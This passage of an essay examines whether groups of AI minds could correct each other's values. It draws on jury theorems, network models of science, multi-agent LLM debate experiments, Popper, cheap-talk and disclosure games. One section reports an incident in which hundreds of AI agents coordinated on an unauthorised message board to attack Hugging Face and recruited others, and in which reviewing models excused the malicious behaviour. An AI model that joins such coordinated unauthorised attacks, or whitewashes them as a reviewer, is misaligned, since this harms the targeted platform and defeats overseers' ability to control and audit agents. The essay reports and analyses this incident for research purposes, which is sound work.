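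Thompson also reran the simulation with groups chosen to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure. These groups did worse than the typical random group, so she credited the original result to randomness, which often improves algorithms, rather than to diversity. She added that an agent that checked every point would do better than any of the groups.

Her criticism refutes the claim that mathematics has proved diversity better than ability. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a later replication, concluded more mildly that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models give no reliable evidence about when. But the objection about copies has less force for artificial minds, because a successor civilization could well pick its best mind and make 10,000 copies of it. The repaired theorem, though trivial, describes what the civilization would lose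 by doing so. The model exaggerates the loss because, as Thompson points out, it doesn't let copies divide the work. Real copies could each search a different region, but they would still miss any question that none of them would think to ask.

### Keeping a minority idea alive

Judges who start out independent can lose their independence by listening to one another. The philosopher Kevin Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, gives the example of a bag of red and blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common in the bag. If the first person announces red, a second who has drawn two blue and one red should also announce red, because the first must have drawn at least two reds. Later announcements reveal very little about what anyone drew, and the whole group can settle on the wrong colour even though everyone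 reasoned well. Showing one another the marbles would prevent this. Minds that publish their reasons along with their moral judgements do something similar.

Sharing all the evidence can also cause trouble when people get evidence only by acting. In a model that Zollman studied in 2007, doctors know that an old drug works half the time, but not whether a new one works 50.1 or 49.9 per cent of the time. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that seems better, then updates on their own results and those of any colleagues they are in contact with. If the new drug is better but they all give up on it, nobody learns any more about it, and the mistake becomes permanent.

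When every doctor sees every result, one unlucky run can lead them all to abandon the new drug. In a ring, where each doctor hears from only two neighbours, some are likely to keep using it long enough for better evidence to build up and spread. Zollman found that groups with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more often right.

Ulcer research may have gone wrong in this way. In 1954 Eddy Palmer reported that he had found no bacteria in stomach samples from more than 1,000 patients, but he had used a stain that shows the bacterium that causes ulcers poorly. The idea that bacteria cause ulcers then received little attention until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it around 1980, work that won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. How far Palmer's study was to blame is debated, and *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021) tested the usual account with a digital analysis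 of texts.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran Zollman's model with a much wider range of settings. Less communication helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that the group was small, each round produced little data, and the two options were almost equally good. With ten doctors and 1,000 patients each per round, the advantage was under two percentage points when the better drug worked 51 per cent of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5 per cent. With 100 doctors and Zollman's original drugs, the ring was right every time and the fully connected group was right 99.12 per cent of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average to agree, compared with 20 for the connected group.

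Rosenstock and colleagues think there are better remedies for hard problems than withholding data. Some researchers can be stubborn or exploratory and keep testing an idea that looks unpromising, and the community can demand more evidence before it drops an idea. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that what keeps rival ideas alive can also delay agreement on a good one. In another of Zollman's models, doctors who were both poorly connected and very sure of their first opinions often had not reached agreement even after 10,000 rounds.

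Moral questions probably resemble the hard cases, since few people work on any one of them and the evidence is thin. But isolation helps only if the groups eventually share what they learn. Rival powers that barely talked would isolate their thinkers without meaning to, but might never compare their findings. A single government could pay a few groups to keep working on unpopular ideas and share the results with everyone.

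### Which value questions have an answer to find

Condorcet's voters, Hong and Page's searchers and Zollman's doctors all face a common question whose answer does not depend on what they decide. Some questions that bear on values are like this. Whether the small minds suffer is a question of fact, and many independent investigators should get it right more often than one. Whether neglecting them contradicts a principle the civilization already accepts is largely a question of logic, which the judges can answer better by checking one another's reasoning than by voting.

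The question of what an agent would value after careful reflection may also have an answer, but it is a separate question for each agent unless their reflections would converge. Judges that are near-copies of one another would be answering the same question, but they would make the same mistakes. Judges with different origins avoid that problem but may be answering different questions, and it is unclear whether agents with opposed aims can correct one another at all. The most useful judges would share an aim and differ in their evidence, methods and history, as scientists in rival laboratories do.

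If there is a moral truth, whether the small minds' suffering matters has one answer for everybody. Condorcet's theorem could then apply, because it does not require anyone to find out who was right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral standard constructed by the society itself would also work, provided that it existed before the vote. But the theorem requires judges who are right more than half the time, and nobody can check that on a disputed moral question without already knowing the answer. Nor can anyone measure how much the judges' moral errors overlap without an agreed list of errors. Agreement can be measured, but it does not show whether the judges share an insight or a mistake.

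Hong and Page's searchers and Zollman's doctors need a way to measure success as well as a right answer to find. The searchers can see the value of every point they reach, and the doctors can count how many patients recover. A civilization that began to protect its small minds might see them suffer less, but only those who already thought this suffering mattered would count that as success.

Other value questions have no answer of this kind. If two groups want the same star system for different purposes, a vote can settle the dispute, but neither result has to be a mistake. Voters may also be answering different questions without realising it. In a presidential election, for example, some may ask who would best promote the public good and others who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences. If half the successors voted on whether the small minds suffer and the other half on whether protecting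 them was worth the cost, the majority vote would not settle either question.

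## What experiments with groups of AI models show

The jury theorem and Zollman's networks describe idealised judges, but researchers can also observe disagreement in real groups of language models, which are AI systems that read and write text. In a typical experiment, several models answer a question separately, then spend a few rounds reading one another's answers and reasons and revising their own before a majority vote. Researchers call this "multi-agent debate", although nobody assigns the models sides to defend. It tests whether a model that has noticed a mistake can persuade the others.

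### Leaving a wrong majority

In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) gave AI models logic puzzles about characters who always tell the truth, always lie, or may do either. Three models each assigned a role to every character, then debated one character at a time and revised their answers. Every puzzle had a known solution, so the researchers could check whether each revision improved the answer.

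A model that began in a correct majority ended up correct more than 97 per cent of the time. Models that began in a wrong majority seldom left it. Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4 per cent of such cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0 per cent, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in only 3.6 per cent. Groups rarely reversed a wrong majority, but these reversals improved their final accuracy more than any other kind of change, especially on the harder puzzles.

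The groups still did better after debate. On puzzles with four characters, their majority votes solved 17 per cent before the debate and 69 per cent after it. With eight characters, the figure rose from 3 to 36 per cent. But the debate also made the models go back over each puzzle one character at a time, which might help a model working alone too. Comparing scores before and after the debate cannot separate this effect from the effect of the models' exchanges with one another.

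### Arguing compared with thinking again

*The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) did separate them. Teams of ten copies of one small model answered difficult arithmetic problems or university-level multiple-choice questions. In the debates, each agent read the other nine agents' answers and reasons before revising its own answer. In the alternative, called self-correction, each agent saw only its own previous answer and received a similar instruction to reconsider. Both versions ran for three rounds and ended in a vote. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

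| Model and test | One agent, one attempt | Ten agents, self-correction | Ten agents, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, arithmetic | 25.6 | 61.0 | 58.8 |
| Ministral, arithmetic | 24.7 | 48.3 | 20.7 |
| Llama, arithmetic | 19.7 | 41.0 | 39.3 |
| Qwen, university questions | 57.3 | 66.7 | 60.7 |
| Ministral, university questions | 53.7 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| Llama, university questions | 46.0 | 47.7 | 45.0 |

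Debate scored below self-correction in every row of the table, although chance could explain the gaps for Llama. Debate also required processing two to three times as much text as self-correction. Qwen did better at arithmetic after reading other agents' work on unrelated problems (63.2 per cent) than after reading their work on the same problem, though the unrelated work may have contained some useful arithmetic.

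Debate can make a group abandon a right answer that its members have already found, as happened with teams of ten Ministral agents doing arithmetic. In 100 cases, the teams were right after self-correction and wrong after debate. In 96 of those cases, at least one agent had the right answer before the debate started, and in 56 a majority did.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found better results for debate. They tested groups of three copies of one model on 2,400 questions, using small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. For Qwen and Gemma, debate was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than a simple vote on the first answers. For Llama the gain was 0.5 points, which could be chance. Debate was also more accurate than solitary reflection for Llama, which got worse when it reconsidered alone, but there was no clear difference for the other two. The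 smaller groups and easier questions may explain why these results are more favorable to debate than Bertalanič and Fortuna's.

However, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate than after solitary reflection. The rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for Qwen, 3.6 for Gemma and 7.4 for Llama, whose groups were unanimously wrong on 19.2 per cent of questions after debate and 11.8 per cent after reflection. For a civilization trying to find its own mistakes, a unanimous error is worse than a disputed one, because nobody is left to question it.

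### How dissent disappears

The agents usually reached agreement by joining the larger side. When a group began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When the original majority was wrong, debating groups of Qwen and Llama unanimously adopted its answer in 76 per cent of cases. Without communication, the figures were 54 per cent for Qwen and 43 per cent for Llama.

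Batra and colleagues then let some groups talk for twelve rounds. Among groups that had disagreed at the start, 94 to 99 per cent were unanimous by the end, compared with about 36 per cent of groups whose members reflected alone. By the effective-number formula, the three debating agents were equivalent to between 1.02 and 1.07 independent judges, and the three solitary ones to between 1.70 and 2.10. Three agents who had all found the truth would also count as about one judge, but accuracy barely rose, so most of the extra agreement did not reflect extra knowledge.

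*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) reports that debate removes almost all disagreement within one round, and that by the third round every wrong decision is unanimous. A verification vote corrected some errors when held before the debate but none when held after. So a society that wants to know how divided it is should record its members' opinions before they discuss them. *Silent Dissent* (2026) finds that models that yield to a majority still represent the premise they started from, so anyone able to read a model's internal states might still recover an objection that the model had stopped making.

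In Zollman's model, doctors sometimes did better when each heard from only a few colleagues. When Bertalanič and Fortuna let each Qwen agent read the opinions of two colleagues instead of nine, the agents copied almost as much and accuracy hardly changed. One likely reason for the difference is that the doctors keep treating patients, so a doctor who disagrees with the others gathers new evidence. The Qwen agents had only the question and one another's opinions, so an agent that disagreed had no new evidence to share.

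Models respond to arguments rather than simply following the crowd. When Batra and colleagues showed models either a colleague's bare answer or its reasoning without the final answer, the reasoning had more influence, accounting for 69 per cent of the combined effect on Qwen and 60 per cent on Gemma. But when a model explains why it changed its mind, it may have already made the change before working out the reasons. The researchers took cases where an agent had switched answers and made it answer immediately after reading its colleagues' responses, before it had written any reasoning. Depending on the model, 49 to 65 per cent of these answers already matched the one the agent would later argue for, compared with 13 to 35 per cent among agents that switched after reflecting alone.

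That matters because the minimal definition of correction requires those who decide to change their values for reasons that others can examine. If successors resembled these models, the reasons in their published debates would not always be the ones that had changed anyone's mind.

### Stronger models and mixed groups

It is unclear whether more capable models are better at resisting a shared mistake. In the logic puzzles, the stronger models abandoned wrong majorities far more often than the weakest one did. But when Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated their arithmetic test with a Qwen model more than four times as large, the larger model conformed more. By the last round, an average of 96.5 per cent of a team's agents gave the same answer, and debate scored 58.6 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent for self-correction.

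They also tried a small model that reasons at length before it answers. It rarely changed its answer. On the university questions it got 90 per cent right after debate and 87 per cent after self-correction. On arithmetic it got 72.0 per cent after debate and 73.6 per cent after self-correction. Each test had only 100 questions, so these differences amount to a few questions. All these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026, which might be harder to sway, or might argue more persuasively for a mistake.

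Using different models instead of copies may help less than hoped, since Kohli's panel suggests that models from different developers share many mistakes. Bertalanič and Fortuna combined five copies of one model with five of another, and in six of eight comparisons the mixed team did worse than ten copies of its better member. The worst losses probably came from the weaker model's votes rather than its arguments. A team of Qwen and Llama scored 33.7 per cent on arithmetic after debate and only 35.0 per cent without any debate, whereas a team made up only of Qwen copies scored about 60 per cent either way. But Llama and Ministral together reached 62.0 per cent on arithmetic after debate, although neither had passed 40 per cent when debating with its own copies.

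*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025), an earlier test with older models, also reported mixed results. It used ten different groups of three, drawn from GPT-4o mini, Llama and Mistral models. On common-sense questions, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones. But on a general-knowledge exam, the group with one model of each kind improved from 57.8 to 63.4 per cent.

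Variety does seem to preserve some disagreement. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three models from different companies debated 1,754 questions, each in its own role, such as a cautious auditor who resists conformity. After two rounds, they were still split two to one on 39.1 per cent of the questions. The lone dissenter was right in about a quarter of these splits. The majority vote was correct on 74.3 per cent of all questions, and siding with the dissenter whenever the dissenter was right would have raised this to 84.3 per cent.

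Knowing when to overrule the majority is difficult. He and colleagues first gave another language model the record of each debate and let it overrule the majority, but this gave worse results than keeping the majority's answer. They think this model probably shared the debaters' blind spots. They then trained a simple statistical program on signs such as whether the dissenter had held its position throughout and had brought new arguments. In 81.2 per cent of the cases where this program overruled the majority, the majority was wrong and the dissenter was right. They tuned the program separately for each set of questions to get the largest gain, which may have inflated this figure. Some of the signs came from a language model's ratings of the arguments.

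Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, propose a different remedy, a trained controller that decides which other models' messages each model receives. They report better accuracy on mathematics and question-answering tasks. But the controller learns from whether the group's final answer is right, and the program that protects dissenters also needs examples in which someone knows which model was right. Disputes about final values provide no such examples, so a civilization could only train these tools on settled questions of fact and hope that they also worked on questions of value.

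### Moral questions

A third of the questions that Batra and colleagues used concern values. Some have an expected answer, such as whether a student should hand in a classmate's essay when there is no realistic chance of getting caught. On these, debate raised accuracy by less than one percentage point for Qwen and Llama over a vote on the first answers. Unanimous wrong answers were more common after debate than after solitary reflection, at 9.7 versus 6.1 per cent for Qwen and 12.8 versus 5.4 per cent for Llama. An answer counts as wrong if it contradicts the label in the data. An AI model, Claude Opus 5, wrote many of the questions and their labels, mostly with Western liberal democracies in mind, and the researchers report no independent human check of its work.

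Other questions have defensible answers on both sides, such as whether a school should stream pupils by ability from the age of 11 if doing so would raise average results but widen the gap between the top and bottom groups. On moral trade-offs of this kind, Qwen's groups were unanimous 37 percentage points more often after debate than after solitary reflection, and on disputes about public policy 34 points more often. Since neither side was in error, this agreement corrected no mistakes and removed a disagreement that a society might have good reason to keep.

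Debate had almost no effect on agreement about clear moral norms, because the agents already agreed. Agents that all shared a blind spot, such as the successors' disregard for the small minds, would also agree from the start, so there would be no dissenter for debate to silence or protect.

### Objectors among 1,200 agents

Much more capable agents have argued with one another outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, after coordinating on an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

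At least two agents objected. Readers who discussed *Brief independent investigation* on the online forum LessWrong quote the reasoning of one that noticed what another agent was doing, called it "malicious activity" and stayed out. Another vetoed one of the group's plans, although it had already taken part in the attack. But some agents recruited others for the attack by pointing out how many agents would benefit. The recruits included agents that had almost used up their budgets.

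The first agent's refusal kept it out of the attack but did not stop the rest, while the second agent's veto changed what the group did. The second agent may have had more influence because it was already a participant, but one case is not enough to tell. Roughly 500 agents used the board without joining the attack, but they did not necessarily object to it, since some may never have had the chance to join.

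According to the same readers, the investigators could examine only one week of activity and could not question the main model involved. They relied heavily on models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family to read the records, and one of those models had played a small part in the incident. In one case, the model reading a record failed to describe plainly malicious and deceptive behaviour as such. When the investigators asked a second model to check, it suggested that the first had overstated the problem. As with He and colleagues' judge, a reviewer that resembles the agents it reviews may excuse the same behaviour they do.

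### Groups without institutions

None of these groups had lasting institutions such as courts, fixed terms of office or protection for objectors. The debates ended after two to twelve rounds and the message board ran for only days, so no group could return to a question years later with new evidence. The experiments therefore show how models behave when only conversation connects them, which is the weakest form of the open society that Mill and Popper defended.

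In one test, Batra and colleagues described a message's author to the models either as a professor or as an ordinary member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown record on similar questions. The record influenced all three models more than the status did, and a professor with a poor record influenced them less than an author with no description. Agents like these might therefore listen to a dissenter who had often been right, if a trusted institution kept the records. That institution could score past answers about bridges or medicines far more easily than past judgements about final values.

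## Whether criticism works between agents with different final values

In those experiments the models disagreed about answers, but they had the same task. Successors whose values come from different sources might disagree about what is worth doing, and it is not obvious that they could then teach one another anything.

Suppose one agent, the scholar, values only knowledge, so it thinks any discovery makes the world better, whoever makes it. Another, the healer, values only the absence of suffering and would be as content with an empty universe as with a happy one. The scholar experiments on the small minds, and they suffer. Most people would say that both agents are wrong about what matters, and each agent has a strong motive to tell the other that it is wrong.

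### Five mistakes a critic can point out

Suppose the scholar believes that the small minds feel nothing. This is a factual error, and the healer, who has studied the small minds, can show this. The scholar values every truth, so it will listen carefully and add the finding to its archive. It may then carry on as before, because nothing it wants depends on whether its subjects feel pain.

The healer does better if it can show that the scholar has chosen a poor means to its own end. Perhaps minds in distress sort data badly, so the experiments yield less knowledge. The scholar then has its own reason to relieve the distress, and the small minds benefit as much as if it had come to care about them. It would lose that reason, and they would lose the benefit, if it found a way to get good data from minds in distress.

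The healer can also point out an inconsistency in the scholar's commitments without sharing them. The scholar holds that knowledge counts equally whoever has it, yet it deletes small minds that have learned things recorded nowhere else. But the healer cannot choose how the scholar resolves this conflict. The scholar might start sparing its subjects, or it might decide that only its own archive ever mattered. Forethought points out that agents can differ over how to settle conflicts among their preferences, and over whether consistency is worth having.

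A critic may also raise a consideration that the other agent has neglected but would endorse. Suppose the scholar has counted only truths that someone can write down. The healer asks whether knowing what an experience is like also counts, and the scholar agrees that it does. If a value error is a value that its holder would give up after better reflection, the healer has corrected one. But the result may appal the healer, because a scholar that wants to know every experience may decide to produce each variety of agony at least once. A critic with different aims therefore has a reason to withhold some good criticisms.

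Finally, the healer may tell the scholar that its final value is mistaken because knowledge is not the only thing that matters. When the scholar asks why, every answer the healer can think of eventually appeals to the badness of suffering, which the scholar does not accept. The healer could criticise the scholar's methods or consistency by starting from something the scholar already wanted, but here it has no such starting point.

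### Whether an argument can reach a final value

David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that a desire goes against reason only when it rests on a false belief or leads an agent to choose means that will not work. Many later Humeans add inconsistency and failures of imagination. On their view, the healer can correct nearly everything about the scholar except its love of knowledge.

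Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, makes a similar point in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. He concludes that, among all the minds that a trillion bits or fewer could specify, at least one would reject any given argument, however convincing it seems to us. Suppose that a transistor in some mind outputs +3 volts when the mind assents to an argument. An engineer could build a near-copy with a "little gray man" under a trapdoor, who climbs out at that moment and sets the transistor to −3 volts. For the argument to persuade the near-copy too, some force from outside the machinery would have to overpower the little man. Yudkowsky infers that compulsion is a property of the minds that process arguments and "not a property of arguments". He also rejects the hope that an AI might look over its code, judge it unreasonable and hand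 it back, since the code itself would be doing the judging.

This defeats the hope that some argument must move the scholar, but moral realism can survive it. Yudkowsky's reasoning applies to science as well. In his example, two reasoners draw four red balls and one white ball from a barrel, and one puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7 while the other puts it at 2/7. Both apply the laws of probability correctly, but they began with different assumptions about the barrel. Nobody concludes that there is no fact about what the barrel contains. In the same way, a realist can hold that suffering is bad and that the scholar's design prevents it from seeing this. (On the reflective reading of error, a love of knowledge that survives every improvement the scholar accepts is no error by the scholar's standards.)

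The argument also covers every possible mind, but a successor civilization will contain only the minds that somebody builds. Yudkowsky allows that some arguments might compel every neurologically intact human. Whether the healer's arguments could persuade most successors depends on how those successors are designed and trained.

Realists disagree about what would happen if the scholar came to believe that suffering is bad. Externalists think a moral belief need not motivate anyone, so the scholar could accept this one and continue its work. Internalists think the belief would give the scholar some motive to stop. Forethought expects that people who foresaw such an effect might prefer not to learn the truth. The scholar would face a dilemma, because it wants to learn every truth, and learning this one would make it less eager to find the rest.

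Forethought also discusses the view that goodness is a property of experiences, and that anyone who has a good experience can perceive its goodness directly. If badness works the same way, the healer should offer the scholar a brief experience of pain instead of arguing. A mind that wants to know everything should accept, if its makers gave it the capacity to feel pain. Forethought sees some merit in the view but warns against confidence in it.

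The healer's chances of persuading the scholar depend most on why the scholar pursues knowledge. Philosophers distinguish wanting something "de re", for what it is, from wanting it "de dicto", under a description. An agent that wants the good de dicto wants whatever is best, and pursues knowledge only because it believes knowledge is best. The healer can dispute that belief like any other. An agent that simply wants knowledge may agree that something else is better and still want knowledge. So the makers of a successor could leave its values open to criticism by training it to treat them as its current best guess about what is worth pursuing. But the system might learn to express this humility without having it.

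### Popper's reply to the pessimists

In *The Myth of the Framework*, Popper rejected the belief that people must share a framework of basic assumptions to have a rational and fruitful discussion. He thought the belief was false, and also dangerous because it leaves people who accept it with no alternative to violence when they disagree. Passages quoted in a Millennial Star blog post, *Myth of the Framework*, show that he conceded the belief has "a kernel of truth", since discussion without a shared framework is hard. But he expected discussions among people who already agree to be pleasant and teach them little. He judged a discussion's fruitfulness by how much the participants learned, how many new answers they thought of and how far it shook their opinions.

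By that measure the scholar and the healer could have an excellent discussion, because each would face questions that none of its own copies would ask. Critical Rationalism's *The Myth of the Framework* (2010), another blog post, stresses that people who part unconvinced often re-examine their ideas afterward, and counts this as progress. It adds that people can agree on what to do while disagreeing about the reasons. None of this requires either agent to give up its final value.

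Popper was writing mainly against the idea that people with different frameworks cannot understand each other. Patton argues in *From Popper to Standpoint Theory* that Thomas Kuhn and W. V. Quine, whom Popper attacked, were not committed to that idea. Someone can learn to reason within a rival framework, see why its members accept a claim, and identify exactly where the two sides disagree. The mathematicians Brouwer and Hilbert used different rules of logic, and each could give reasons for his own. The scholar could easily understand the healer's case in this way, but that understanding would not give the scholar a reason to act on it.

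Popper also complained about followers of Marx and Freud who explained away all criticism, for example as class prejudice or repression. The scholar might similarly treat each objection as interesting evidence about the psychology of healers. Popper hoped for a listener who thinks "I may be wrong and you may be right". A reader of the Critical Rationalism post recalls Popper's story of a Nazi who told him that he did not talk, he shot. Unlike the Nazi, the scholar would talk for as long as anyone liked, but an agent can meet Popper's condition in a discussion of aims only if it thinks its own aims might be wrong.

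### Whether reflection would bring them together

If argument between the two fails, each might still arrive at the same values by thinking for long enough on its own. *Convergence and Compromise*, by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, describes this as the natural hope of people who expect even a world dictator to end up with good values. The hope has some merit, because many moral disputes are really about facts, as when two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI should be good at settling such questions and at exposing errors in reasoning.

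MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this would be enough. They compare present moral agreement to two people who set off from the same spot and have each walked ten metres. The walkers must still be close together, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will put them far apart. A reader of their summary, *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* (2025), modelled a version in which opinions wander at random. The expected distance between two people's views then grows with the square root of time, and is always about 1.4 times the expected distance of either from the starting point. In this model, nothing pulls the walkers towards the truth. Realists dispute that assumption, so the model illustrates the worry but isn't evidence for it.

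Forethought's stronger argument is that reflection would have to settle many details. Even two classical utilitarians, who both want as much pleasure as possible, would have to agree on which experiences are most pleasant and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Two healers could disagree about how many mild aches are as bad as one hour of agony. If there is no moral truth to settle such details, the answers depend on how each agent reflects, and people differ in how much weight they give their first intuitions and how far they are willing to move from them.

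An agent also need not act on what its reflection would conclude. Politicians, for example, choose advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to carry it out. An argument that would persuade someone after a million years of thought may not persuade them today, and Forethought imagines trying to explain the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest. The scholar and the healer start much further apart than two humans, who have similar bodies, needs and fears. Anyone who expects them to converge therefore has to assume that the truth itself strongly influences what agents conclude.

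### Why opposed aims spoil testimony

Different final values also interfere with simpler corrections, including factual ones, because an agent has to consider why the other is telling it something. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) works out how much information can pass between two parties whose interests partly conflict.

Suppose the scholar has learned that distress spoils its data and must decide how much to spend on relief. Only the healer can measure the distress, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The scholar wants its spending to match the distress. The healer wants the same amount plus b, where b is its bias. It does not want unlimited spending, because the money comes from a budget that also helps other minds. Each agent's loss is the square of the gap between the actual spending and the amount it wants. The healer sends a message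 that the scholar cannot check and that has no direct effect on either agent's loss. Economists call this "cheap talk".

If the scholar believed the healer's exact figures, the healer would add b to each one. If the scholar then subtracted b, the healer would add 2b, and exact figures would soon be useless. Crawford and Sobel proved that in equilibrium, when neither side can gain by changing its own behaviour, the sender (here, the healer) in effect reports only which of several intervals contains the truth.

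With b = 0.05, the healer can credibly distinguish three levels of distress: low (0 to 0.13), medium (0.13 to 0.47) and high (0.47 to 1). The scholar responds with the midpoint of the interval, so it spends about 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. The healer has no reason to lie, because at each boundary it is indifferent between the two messages. When distress is 0.13, for instance, it would like spending of 0.18, which is about as far from 0.07 as from 0.30. For the healer to be indifferent at every boundary, each interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b. If N intervals are to fit between 0 and 1, the shortest must have length

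(1 − 2N(N − 1)b) / N.

This is positive only if 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. At b = 0.05, that expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so three is the limit. Three intervals cut the scholar's typical error (the root mean square) from about 0.29 to about 0.13. At b = 0.25, the expression is exactly 1 for two intervals, so only one interval is possible and the healer's message conveys nothing. The scholar does just as well by spending 0.5 without asking, even though both agents want more relief when distress is worse.

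The intervals are the best the two agents can do. In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk*, Dean (2017) notes that there is always another equilibrium in which the sender babbles and the receiver ignores it, even when their interests are close. Two agents with a history of mistrust might get stuck in that equilibrium.

There are some ways around the limit. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) reviews work showing that several rounds of conversation, a neutral mediator or an unreliable channel can convey more information than a single reliable message. In an example by the economist Roger Myerson, a sender who would say nothing useful over a reliable channel uses a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time. The sender releases the pigeon in just one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows which situation holds, but if it does not, the receiver cannot tell whether the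 bird got lost or was never sent. That ambiguity makes the sender willing to use the pigeon. In the paper's model, noise helps for almost every level of bias, but communication still never conveys the whole truth.

Current AI models reveal much more than the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight of them the sender's part in Crawford and Sobel's game. The models usually gave an exact number, the true figure plus their own bias, rather than a vague interval. With a bias of b = 0.12, where the theory allows only two intervals, their messages carried on average about 4.5 times as much information as it predicts, excluding one model that often broke the required format. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. When the researchers told them how many intervals the theory allows, the models that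 reason at length named a correct interval in 20 to 99 per cent of their messages, so they could play strategically but did not do so unprompted.

People in laboratory versions of the game also reveal more than the theory predicts, so a habit of honesty can carry information between agents whose aims conflict. But the receiver in the experiment with models was a statistical program that learned each model's constant exaggeration from the data and removed it. The scholar could do the same only if the healer exaggerated consistently and the scholar had a record of past reports to compare with the truth. An honest healer would also be worse off for its honesty, because the scholar would spend exactly what the scholar wanted.

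### What rivals can bring out when evidence is checkable

Crawford and Sobel's limit applies to claims that the listener has to take on trust. The scholar can follow a proof, repeat a measurement or notice a contradiction in its own archive without trusting the healer, and a proof's validity does not depend on who presents it. But the healer chooses which evidence to present. It will produce every experiment in which the small minds suffered and may leave out those in which they did not.

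Courts deal with biased parties by hearing both sides. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1985) examines when this works, using a model in which interested parties give a decision maker information it can verify. A sophisticated decision maker who is well informed about the relevant issues and the parties' preferences may not need competition between them, because it can assume the worst about whatever a party leaves out. If a seller will not show the results of a safety test, the buyer concludes that the product failed, so every seller with a passing result shows it. A naive or poorly informed decision maker cannot reason this way. Competition alone does not generally make up for its lack of knowledge or sophistication, but it can when the parties' interests are opposed strongly enough.

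Suppose a magistrate has to decide whether a scholar may run an experiment. The scholar gains by producing the full facts whenever they would lead the magistrate to allow it, and a healer gains by producing them whenever they would lead the magistrate to refuse. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) proves a result of this kind for two senders who can freely disclose evidence but cannot fake it. Every equilibrium leads to the decision a fully informed receiver, here the magistrate, would make, except where the receiver is indifferent. With only one sender, the receiver does no better and sometimes does worse, because a scholar arguing alone could win approval for experiments the magistrate would have refused if it had known everything.

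When disclosing evidence takes resources, rivalry can lead each side to disclose less. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (2026) studies senders who cannot lie but can conceal, and who each have different evidence about the same question. A sender with favourable evidence expects the other's evidence to move the decision maker towards the truth too, so it has less reason to disclose its own. If concealment takes resources instead, the same expectation encourages disclosure, because a sender with bad news expects it to come out anyway. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) calls disclosures substitutes in the first case and complements in the second. A civilization that relies on rival critics should therefore make evidence easy to present and hard to hide.

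Criticism could work better between artificial minds, since minds that others can inspect cannot easily conceal what they know. Inspection could turn some claims the listener couldn't otherwise check into evidence, for example if the scholar could look inside the healer and see the true measurement.

All these results take the decision maker's aims as given. The healer can prove to the magistrate that the small minds suffer, but not that suffering matters. The proof will settle the case if the magistrate cares about suffering. If the scholar is its own magistrate, even an accurate proof will change nothing, because the scholar does not care about suffering. Rivals with opposed values are therefore very good at uncovering facts, and they are most useful before a judge who cares about several things or is still unsure what to care about.

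### Correction and persuasion

The healer wants the scholar to stop causing suffering, and by the healer's standards any method that achieves this is good. A sound argument might work, but so might flattery, a misleading story or a sentence that exploits a flaw in the scholar's design. All of these are forms of persuasion, but only the sound argument fits the minimal definition of correction, because the scholar and others can check whether it holds.

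One test is whether the method would have worked equally well for the opposite conclusion. A flaw that lets the healer implant compassion would also let somebody else implant cruelty, so a change of heart produced this way is no evidence that the new value is better. Pressure can change beliefs too. Forethought cites the Mormon Church, which gave up polygamy in 1890 under intense pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. They may well be right, but the government's pressure is not evidence that they are.

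In the discussion below the MacAskill and Moorhouse summary, a reader suggested that even a few people who sincerely seek the good could slowly pull everyone else towards it. Moorhouse answered that this works only if better moral views are also more persuasive, and that bad views might spread more easily even among people who reason very well. The reader replied that if truth and persuasiveness were unrelated, the sincere few would still push others somewhat in the right direction. The danger would come if true views tended to be less persuasive, for instance because the moral truth was too convoluted to compete with simpler ideas.

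A sensible scholar will anticipate this and guard against the healer's eloquence. It might accept only arguments that it can check step by step, or ask a third agent with no stake in the outcome to look for tricks. These precautions protect it from manipulation, but they also make it harder to convince of a true moral insight that nobody can yet prove.

### Moral trade

Two agents can also improve the world by each other's standards without either changing its mind, which philosophers call moral trade. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about preventing litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world is better for it.

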